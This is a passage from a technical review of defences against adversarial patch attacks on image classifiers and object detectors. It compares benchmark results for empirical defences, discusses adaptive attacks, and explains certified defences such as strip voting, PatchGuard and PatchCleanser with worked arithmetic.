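|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, printable | 50.4 | 75.3 | 80.7 | 61.4 | 84.6 |
| YOLOv3, printable | 44.1 | 60.2 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 85.8 |
| YOLOv5s, printable | 28.5 | 18.2 | 74.2 | 43.0 | 84.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, natural-looking | 65.2 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| YOLOv3, natural-looking | 61.5 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 86.0 |
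| YOLOv5s, natural-looking | 34.8 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 62.9 |

PAD brought all three detectors to about 85% against the printable patch, but left YOLOv5s more than 20 points behind the others against natural-looking patches. PAD processes the image without using the detector, so it should miss much the same patches for every detector. The gap is probably there because the missed patches do more damage to YOLOv5s, which also had by far the lowest score without a defence.

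Noisy patches are much easier to remove. A 100×100 DPatch in the corner lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 3.8%, and each of the four defences restored it to at least 94%.

In a broader comparison in 2025, Zheng and colleagues used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patches, pasted them into INRIA and COCO photographs, and tested 11 defences on the resulting 94,000 images. The next table shows some of their results for patches that hide people. Each value is the average precision in percent, averaged over the attacks. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't fit the distribution of clean images. DDETR is a transformer-based detector from the DETR family.

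| Detector | No defence | Segment and Complete | Jedi | Gradient smoothing | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 28.4 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| SSD | 16.6 | 46.8 | 47.5 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| CenterNet (one-stage) | 14.7 | 47.8 | 49.4 | 61.9 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Mask R-CNN (two-stage) | 28.9 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 83.0 | 86.8 |
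| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| DDETR | 4.6 | 46.3 | 37.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 66.6 |
| All 11 detectors | 30.7 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 76.5 |

How much a defence helps depends on the detector. NutNet raised DDETR's score by 62 points but lowered YOLOv7's by 1.5. Much of this variation comes from how much the patches hurt each detector without the defence, because a detector that loses little has little to regain. The number of stages doesn't explain it, since YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, and Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, started at about the same level and gained about the same amount from NutNet.

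DDETR does stand out under the most damaging attack, rather than on average. Eight of the nine defences compared had their lowest score on DDETR, from 55.8% for NutNet down to 19.0% for Jedi and less for two others. The exception was PAD, whose lowest score, 41.0%, was on CenterNet. This may be a weakness of transformer-based detectors, but DDETR is the only one in the benchmark.

In the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues also found gradient smoothing better than Jedi on all 11 detectors, whereas Tarchoun and colleagues had found Jedi better. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet reduced the attacks' success most, even though its ability to locate patches was only average. Developers should therefore judge a defence by the detector's accuracy after the defence is applied, not by how accurately the defence locates patches.

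PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. It also did worse than many other defences on 540 real-world frames containing printed patches, because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Zheng and colleagues report that most defences improve average precision only slightly against naturalistic patches. The following table compares T-SEA's noisy patches with GNAP's, which come from an image generator and look like ordinary pictures. "Overlap" is how well the region a defence marks matches the true patch (mIoU, in percent).

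| Defence | T-SEA, average precision | Overlap | GNAP, average precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | – | 73.5 | – |
| Segment and Complete | 48.8 | 21.2 | 73.5 | 0.1 |
| NAPGuard | 79.2 | 77.2 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| PAD | 73.6 | 23.9 | 83.2 | 25.5 |
| NutNet | 68.0 | 18.1 | 80.5 | 38.9 |

The gains against GNAP are small partly because the attack is weak. Even without a defence, the detectors kept 73.5%, and with each defence they scored higher against GNAP than against T-SEA. But the overlap figures also show a problem for defences that learn what patches look like. Segment and Complete found almost nothing, and NAPGuard's overlap dropped from 77% to 11%. PAD and NutNet, which don't rely on examples of patches in the same way, located the GNAP patches at least as well as the noisy ones.

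Zheng and colleagues' explanation, based on two measurements, is that the data distribution matters rather than fine detail. Noisy and naturalistic patches hardly differed in high-frequency detail, but noisy patches resembled each other, while naturalistic ones were further from the rest. Training a defence on noisy patches therefore gives it no examples similar to naturalistic ones.

Results from retraining support this explanation. When the researchers retrained Segment and Complete's segmenter on the benchmark's varied patches, average precision against GNAP rose from 70.0% to 76.9%. Average precision against AdvCloak, an attack they kept out of the training set, rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Retraining doesn't always help this much, since another retrained defence, Adversarial YOLO, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% on the same patches.

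### Defences built for transformers

STRAP-ViT, the 2026 method by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, works on tokens instead of pixels and needs no training. It turns the numbers in each token into a probability distribution p and compares this with q, the average distribution at the same position in clean images. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

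It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The defence then takes these steps:

1. Select the two to eight tokens with the largest divergence, or about 1% to 4% of all tokens.
2. Choose at random from three changes: limit the token's size, shrink it towards a fixed point, or flatten its extreme values.
3. Apply the chosen changes in random order and pass all the tokens on to the transformer.

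The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet with patches 50 pixels wide. GDPA is an attack that uses a generator to make its patches.

| Images | ViT-B/16 | With STRAP-ViT | DINOv2 | With STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.5 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 1.2 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 83.8 |
| LaVAN | 0.3 | 78.5 | 4.1 | 82.2 |
| GDPA | 12.9 | 76.1 | 18.7 | 80.6 |

The protection looks almost complete on both backbones, but the paper has errors that make its figures less trustworthy. Its results for two, three and four patches per image are identical to those for single GDPA patches, and one accuracy in its DINOv2 results is 100.3%. As part of their explanation, Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that the altered tokens cover at least half of the patch, but the four tokens they altered in the test with two 40×40 patches cover at most 1,024 pixels, or 32% of the patches'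 area.

Filtered-ViT, by Khanal and colleagues, filters pixels before the transformer cuts the image into tokens. It replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbourhood:

x̂_i = argmin over z of Σ_j w_ij ‖z − x_j‖

Filtered-ViT computes a weighted median over windows of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels and blends the results. The weight w_ij is larger when pixel j is close to pixel i and similar in colour, and it can also be larger for pixels that receive more attention. Outliers affect a median less than a mean. For example, the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 250 have a mean of about 59 but a median of 12. The transformer then classifies many copies of the image, each showing only a small part of it, and a vote over these classifications determines the final prediction.

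Khanal and colleagues compared it with three models that use the same voting but no filter, all on ImageNet with LaVAN patches in the corners. Their "robust accuracy" counts only votes that favour the correct class by a safe margin, so it isn't comparable with the robust accuracies elsewhere. All figures are in percent:

| Model | Robust, one patch of 1% | Robust, four of 1% | Robust, one of 4% | Clean, one patch of 1% | Clean, four of 1% | Clean, one of 4% |
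|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered-ViT | 53.2 | 46.3 | 36.7 | 85.1 | 79.8 | 67.5 |
| Smoothed-ViT | 43.8 | 31.2 | 35.3 | 77.8 | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| ECViT | 36.9 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 67.5 | 52.7 | 49.9 |

The filter leads Smoothed-ViT by 15 points with four small patches but by only 1.4 points with one large patch of the same total area. This is consistent with how a median filter works. A patch covering 4% of the image is about 45 pixels wide, so a 7×7 window in its interior contains only patch pixels, and the filter can smooth the pattern but not remove it.

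Accuracy on clean images falls as the patches grow, even though those images have no patches. Filtered-ViT is also the most accurate model on clean images. Some of its advantage may therefore come from training or from how the researchers measured accuracy.

Jedi has been tested on both a transformer and a convolutional network. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests, a ViT with Jedi had 70.6% accuracy under Brown and colleagues' attack, about 10 points below its clean accuracy. Tarchoun and colleagues' ResNet-50 with Jedi was also about 10 points below its clean accuracy when attacked. The comparison is rough because the patches differed, but these results don't suggest that Jedi works for only one of the two architectures.

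### Unfamiliar patches and noisy photographs

Kumar and Agarwal trained classifiers that detect patches but don't locate or remove them. They trained each classifier on features from a pretrained VGG-16 or ViT, using only one of the ten ImageNet-Patch patches.

The best architecture depended on whether the patch had appeared in training. When the test images carried the same patch as the training images, VGG-16 features worked best, and the best classifier using them was right 99.0% of the time on ImageNet. When the test images carried one of the other nine patches, the best combination used ViT features and was right 76.9% of the time, while a similar classifier on VGG-16 features averaged about 69%.

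Natural noise that had not appeared in training, such as random specks, lowered these figures much less than a change of patch did. For familiar patches, a linear classifier on VGG-16 features fell from 97.9% to 94.9%. For new patches, the ViT combination lost about 6 points, ending near 71%. Noise also makes the patches more effective, so a noisy camera weakens detection when the classifier is more vulnerable.

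Even 77% may be too optimistic for a patch from a real attacker. Pintor and colleagues made all ten patches with the same procedure on the same three networks, so the new patches are closely related to the familiar one.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of the results above come from patches that someone optimised against an undefended model. If f is the network, D the defence and x ⊕ δ the image with the patch, there are two ways to run the test:

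ready-made: choose δ to maximise L(f(x ⊕ δ)), then measure f(D(x ⊕ δ))

adapted: choose δ to maximise L(f(D(x ⊕ δ))), then measure f(D(x ⊕ δ))

Ready-made patches aren't designed to get past the defence being tested. A defence that blacks out every red square would score perfectly on a collection of red patches but fail on blue ones. Zheng and colleagues call their main test white-box because the attacker had full access to each detector, but the attacker didn't take the defences into account.

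*Saliuitl* (2025) criticises another weakness in earlier defences, which treat a region as adversarial only when a property such as entropy exceeds a fixed threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it.

| Defence | Adapted attack in its own paper | Adapted attack in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Yes, low-entropy patches lost most of their effect | Relatively robust |
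| Segment and Complete | Yes, reported as robust | Easily bypassed |
| PAD | Not in the main tests | Largely unaffected |
| STRAP-ViT | Yes, accuracy up to 15 points below clean | Not included |
| Filtered-ViT | No | Not included |
| Kumar and Agarwal's classifiers | No | Not included |

The two findings on Segment and Complete conflict. The benchmark's finding should count for more because a single successful attack shows that a defence can be beaten.

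Jedi has the best argument for lasting robustness. When Tarchoun and colleagues forced a patch to have low entropy, Jedi detected it less often, but the patch's success rate without any defence fell from 64% to 8%. An effective patch therefore seems to need the high entropy that Jedi detects. They tested this with only one search method on one classification task, so a better search might still find an effective patch with low entropy.

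PAD's robustness is less reassuring. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through Segment Anything, and they attribute the relative robustness of another defence, DIFFender, to the randomness of its diffusion model. Under either explanation, harmful patches may still exist that this attack had trouble finding. Evaluations of such defences should also include attacks that don't need gradients, and average results over many random runs.

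Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested STRAP-ViT with a patch optimised against all three token changes, keeping its divergence within the highest value found in the clean image. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points from the clean level, compared with 2 to 4 points for ready-made patches on ViT-B/16. The defence still helped a great deal, but the tests with ready-made patches had understated the possible damage.

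## Can a classifier be guaranteed to withstand a patch?

A classifier can be guaranteed to withstand a patch, but only on some images and only up to a chosen patch size. The strongest well-documented guarantee on ImageNet covers 62.1% of the test images, for one square patch occupying up to 2% of the image. On those images, the classifier will be right whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

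Researchers turned to such guarantees because defences tested only against known attacks kept failing. Levine and Feizi (2020) recount in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* that Local Gradients Smoothing had the best claimed practical results against 42×42 patches on ImageNet until a stronger attack cut its accuracy to 14%. Their own method is proven to keep at least 13.9% accuracy against any present or future attack with a patch of that size.

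### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof about one image, one classifier and one set of attacks. Let A(x) be all the images an attacker can make by overwriting a single square of at most m×m pixels in image x. If g is the classifier together with its defence, the proof shows that

g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x)

Certified accuracy counts an image only if the prediction is both certified and correct, so it can't exceed clean accuracy. An image without a certificate may still withstand real attacks, because the proof assumes the worst case and real attacks may fall short of it.

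A standard certificate covers only a single patch no larger than m×m. It doesn't cover faint noise over the whole image, and Levine and Feizi found their defended classifier somewhat less accurate under such noise than an ordinary one. Patch size is measured in image pixels, so a sticker that covers 2% of the picture from across the street covers more as the camera approaches, and at some point the certificate no longer applies.

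### Counting votes from narrow strips

Levine and Feizi split the decision into many small ones, most of which the patch can't reach:

1. Blank out the whole image except for a vertical strip b pixels wide, and classify what is left.
2. Do this for a strip starting at every column, wrapping around at the right-hand edge. An image 224 pixels wide gives 224 strips.
3. Count the votes for each class and return the class with the most.

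Suppose the patch occupies columns i to i + m − 1. A strip that starts at column x overlaps it only if x lies between i − b + 1 and i + m − 1. The number of such strips is

(i + m − 1) − (i − b + 1) + 1 = m + b − 1

Every other strip contains only original pixels, so its vote can't change. In the worst case, all the touched strips had voted for the leading class c and now vote for its closest rival c′. Each switch takes one vote from c and gives one to c′, which shrinks the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe if

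n_c > n_c′ + 2(m + b − 1) for every other class c′

where n_c is the number of votes for class c on the clean image.

With strips 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 votes can change, so the lead has to exceed 100. If 140 strips vote for "dog", 35 for "cat" and the remaining 49 for various other classes, the lead is 105 and the image is certified. Even if the attacker moves 50 votes from "dog" to "cat", "dog" wins by 90 to 85. With 137 votes against 38, the lead would be 99 and the image would not be certified.

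By the same arithmetic, a unanimous vote of 224 certifies a patch up to 93 pixels wide, since 2 × (93 + 18) = 222. Two separate 32-pixel patches could touch 100 strips and change the lead by 200. The patch's height doesn't matter. A patch 32 pixels wide and as tall as the image still touches 50 strips, while one 60 pixels wide and 10 high touches 78. Papers usually report results for squares only, and *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022), which uses a similar voting scheme, lists this as a limitation.

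Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images, but a deployed classifier may receive an image that already has a patch. A lead above 100 on the received image would still prove that the patch hadn't changed the answer. But the patch may already have cut the lead by 100 votes, so the clean image would need a lead above 200 to guarantee that the patched image's lead stays above 100. *MRCert* (2026) measures this stricter property, which requires the defence to both restore the correct label on a patched image and certify it.

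On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of the images, with 83.8% clean accuracy. The only earlier certified defence, which bounds the possible values in every layer of the network, certified 30.3% with 47.8% clean accuracy and required too much computation for ImageNet. Levine and Feizi's method runs on ImageNet, but with only 44.6% clean accuracy. A ResNet often can't classify the object from a strip 19 pixels wide, which shows less than a tenth of the picture.

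### Removing the strongest region

*PatchGuard* limits the patch's reach inside the network instead. Its main version uses BagNet-17, a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 ones, so that each location in the final grid depends on only 17×17 pixels. As calculated earlier in connection with receptive fields, a 32×32 patch can then touch a window of at most 6×6 locations. The defence does the following for each class:

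1. Set all negative scores to zero.
2. Find the 6×6 window with the highest total score for this class, and remove it.
3. Add up the scores that remain.

The class with the highest remaining total wins. To see why this works, let t be a wrong class's total score outside the window that the patch can reach, and e the score that the attacker creates inside it. The defence removes a window with some score e′. Since the attacker's window was one of the candidates, e′ is at least e, and what remains is

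t + e − e′ ≤ t

The attacker therefore can't push the wrong class above t, however extreme the patch. In the worst case, the patch wipes out the correct class's score in one window and the defence then removes another. The image gets a certificate if, for every position of the patch, the correct class still wins after both losses.

For example, suppose "cat" scores 60 outside the patch's window and the attacker adds 1,000 inside it. The defence removes at least 1,000, leaving at most 60. "Dog" starts with 300, loses 80 to the patch and 90 to the defence, and keeps 130, so "dog" wins.

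Against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, *PatchGuard* certified 26.0% of the images, with 54.6% clean accuracy. Clipped BagNet, which only limits the size of the scores, certified 7.1%. But when the researchers applied their masking rule to Levine and Feizi's strips, it certified 15.7%, only slightly more than the 14.0% that voting certified, so the benefit of masking depends on the network.

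The guarantee also depends on patch size. The developer must choose the window size in advance, and the version built for 2% patches provides no guarantee against 3% patches.

### Masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* works with any classifier because it masks the image without changing the network. It needs a set of masks in which at least one completely hides the patch, wherever the patch is. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each must be at least m + s − 1 pixels wide to hide a patch of width m. For a 32-pixel patch and masks 33 pixels apart, each mask must be at least 64 pixels wide, and six in each direction, or 36 in all, cover a 224×224 image.

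The defence has two rounds:

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one, and add each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all the resulting labels agree with the copy's first label, return it.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

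The proof requires only that the network classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Two identical masks count as a pair, so the network must also be right under every single mask.

If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely. That copy gets the correct label, so the 36 copies can't all agree on a wrong one. A copy with a wrong label must still show some of the patch. One of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the labels disagree and the defence rejects the copy. A copy whose first mask hid the patch passes, because adding any second mask gives a clean image under two masks. If the correct label was in the minority, the second round therefore finds it. If it was the most common label, the defence rejects every wrong label and returns the correct one by default.

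Checking the condition takes 666 runs of the network per image, one for each distinct pair of 36 masks. In use, a clean image takes only 36 runs if the network predicts the same class for every masked copy.

This approach reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against 2% patches. It probably does better than voting because two 64×64 masks hide at most 16% of the image, while showing the classifier only a 19-pixel strip hides 92%. But a single wrong prediction among the 666 mask pairs prevents the image from being certified, whereas voting tolerates many wrong votes.

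### A transformer behind the votes

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), Salman, Jain and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's voting rule but replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer. They fine-tuned all the networks in the same way, on strips for 30 epochs. The table shows accuracy in percent, with certified accuracy for 32×32 patches, and the time for 1,024 images. WRN-101-2, a wide ResNet, has 126 million weights, and ViT-B has 86 million.

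| Backbone | Clean, no defence | Clean, with voting | Certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 50.6 | 19.8 | 39.8 |
| ViT-T | 72.0 | 52.3 | 22.9 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 79.7 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| WRN-101-2 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 81.7 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |

ViT-S leads ResNet-50, which is similar in size, by 13 points in certified accuracy and 12 in clean accuracy. It is also more than ten times as fast, because it can drop every token that the mask hides completely, while a ResNet has to process the blank pixels too. ViT-S adds the position to each token before dropping any. A visible strip 19 pixels wide usually touches two columns of tokens, which leaves 28 of the 196 to process.

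Using only every tenth strip reduces the time for ViT-B to 3.2 seconds, about five times that of an undefended ResNet-50, and lowers certified accuracy only to 36.9%. Using all the strips but making them 37 pixels wide at test time raises clean accuracy to 73.2% and leaves certified accuracy at 38.2%. Salman and colleagues point out that this clean accuracy is only 3 points below that of an undefended ResNet-50, but it is more than 8 points below that of the same ViT-B without the defence.

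Part of the 13-point gap between ViT-S and ResNet-50 comes from the strip width rather than the architecture. ResNet-50 does poorly with 19-pixel strips, which may be why it certifies fewer images than the smaller ResNet-18. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on 37-pixel strips, and its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%. ViT-S gained only about one point from a better width. With each network at its best width, the gap is 6 points.

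Even those 6 points may not all come from the architecture. The ResNets started from standard public weights, while the transformers started from public DeiT weights, which were trained with CutMix and random erasing. Both techniques prepare a network for images with missing regions.

### Why one vulnerable token doesn't matter here

Transformers do well in this defence even though a patch the size of one token fools an undefended DeiT-S almost every time. The patch can capture attention only when it is in the input. In the example with 224 strips, it appears in at most 50, so at least 174 contain none of the attacker's pixels.

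The proof already counts those 50 votes as lost, so a network that the patch fools in all 50 strips gets the same certificate as one that it fools in 20. Certified accuracy therefore depends only on how well the network classifies strips of clean images.

Transformers are good at classifying images from strips. Salman and colleagues found ViT-S up to 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on this task, which they attribute to the global reach of attention. This explanation fits Gu and colleagues' finding that DeiT copes better than a ResNet with randomly damaged tokens.

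### ImageNet results and the effect of training

The next table compares the methods on ImageNet against one square patch covering 2% of the image. All figures are in percent.

| Method | Backbone | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | BagNet | ImageNet labels | 49.5 | 7.1 |
| Levine and Feizi | ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, on strips | 44.4 | 14.0 |
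| *PatchGuard* | BagNet-17 | ImageNet labels | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50, wider strips | ImageNet labels, then strips | – | 27 |
| Salman and colleagues | ViT-B | DeiT weights, then strips | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| *PatchCleanser* | Probably ViT-B/16 | ImageNet weights, then Cutout | 83.9 | 62.1 |

*PatchCleanser* tests a ResNet, a ViT and ResMLP, and its headline figures are almost certainly for the ViT. Its reported clean accuracy with the defence is higher than that of Salman and colleagues' undefended ViT-B, so it must have started from a stronger network. Some of its 24-point lead in certified accuracy comes from that stronger network rather than from the masking.

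Even so, 62.1% is high compared with the results of adversarial training. Networks trained on whole-image noise kept at most 21.9% accuracy under Croce and Hein's patch, which had a quarter of the area.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than *PatchCleanser* in their tests, with only one round of masking. They arrange the masks so that exactly k of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

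That rule appears to have a gap. With a 32×32 patch, 64×64 masks and k = 4, the method uses 196 masks. Four of them hide the patch and give the correct label, but in the worst case the attacker controls the other 192 labels. The attacker could leave one of those correct and make the other 191 agree on a wrong class. The correct label would then appear five times instead of four, and the defence would return the wrong class. Unless the full proof rules this case out, the *PatchCleanser* figures are safer to rely on.

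Training can affect certified accuracy far more than the choice of network. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied *PatchCleanser* to German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, *PatchCleanser* certified 1.7% of the images for a wide convolutional network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. With training that prepared the networks for masks, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, and clean accuracy with the defence fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 points. Certification fails when a network misreads a masked sign, which the ordinarily trained networks often did. Each result comes from a single training run on 2,000 test images, but gains of more than 50 points are too large to be due to chance.

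The same experiment shows that certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under an actual attack. With ordinary training, *PatchCleanser* had 72.8% and 74.6% accuracy against real adversarial patches, although it could certify almost nothing. But the researchers made those patches for the undefended networks, so a patch designed to get past the masks might have lowered accuracy further.

Speed remains a problem for most of these methods. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes a three-way trade-off between speed, clean accuracy and certified accuracy. It combines layers with small and large receptive fields, and developers can adjust the balance to suit the available computing time.

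### A warning instead of the correct answer

Certified detection offers a weaker guarantee. On a certified image, the defence either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Because it doesn't have to recover the label from a patched image, it can handle larger patches, and *PatchCensor* (2021) covers patches up to 25% of the image.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its method can certify almost all correctly classified ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. The backbone is a masked autoencoder, which should handle masks well because of its pretraining.

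An attacker can exploit this approach by setting off the alarm on purpose. That may be acceptable if a person can check the image, but it can disable a driverless car. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also criticises certified detection for relying on such fallbacks too often.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certificates to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. It gives lower bounds on precision and recall instead of accuracy.

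### Certificates for object detectors

Certified methods for detectors mostly deal with patches that hide objects. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first. It uses a certified image classifier to look for regions that seem to contain an object, and raises an alarm if the detector has no box there. It sometimes raises false alarms on clean images. It also doesn't protect the labels, so a patch could still change one from "person" to "dog".

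*ObjectSeeker* (2022) masks parts of the image so that the detector can find the object in a version without the patch. It needs no alarms, and it can certify an object's label as well as its presence. The paper reports high certified robustness, compared with only a limited level for *DetectorGuard*. A guarantee against hidden objects doesn't prevent an attacker from making the detector report objects that don't exist, and a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there can also cause an accident.
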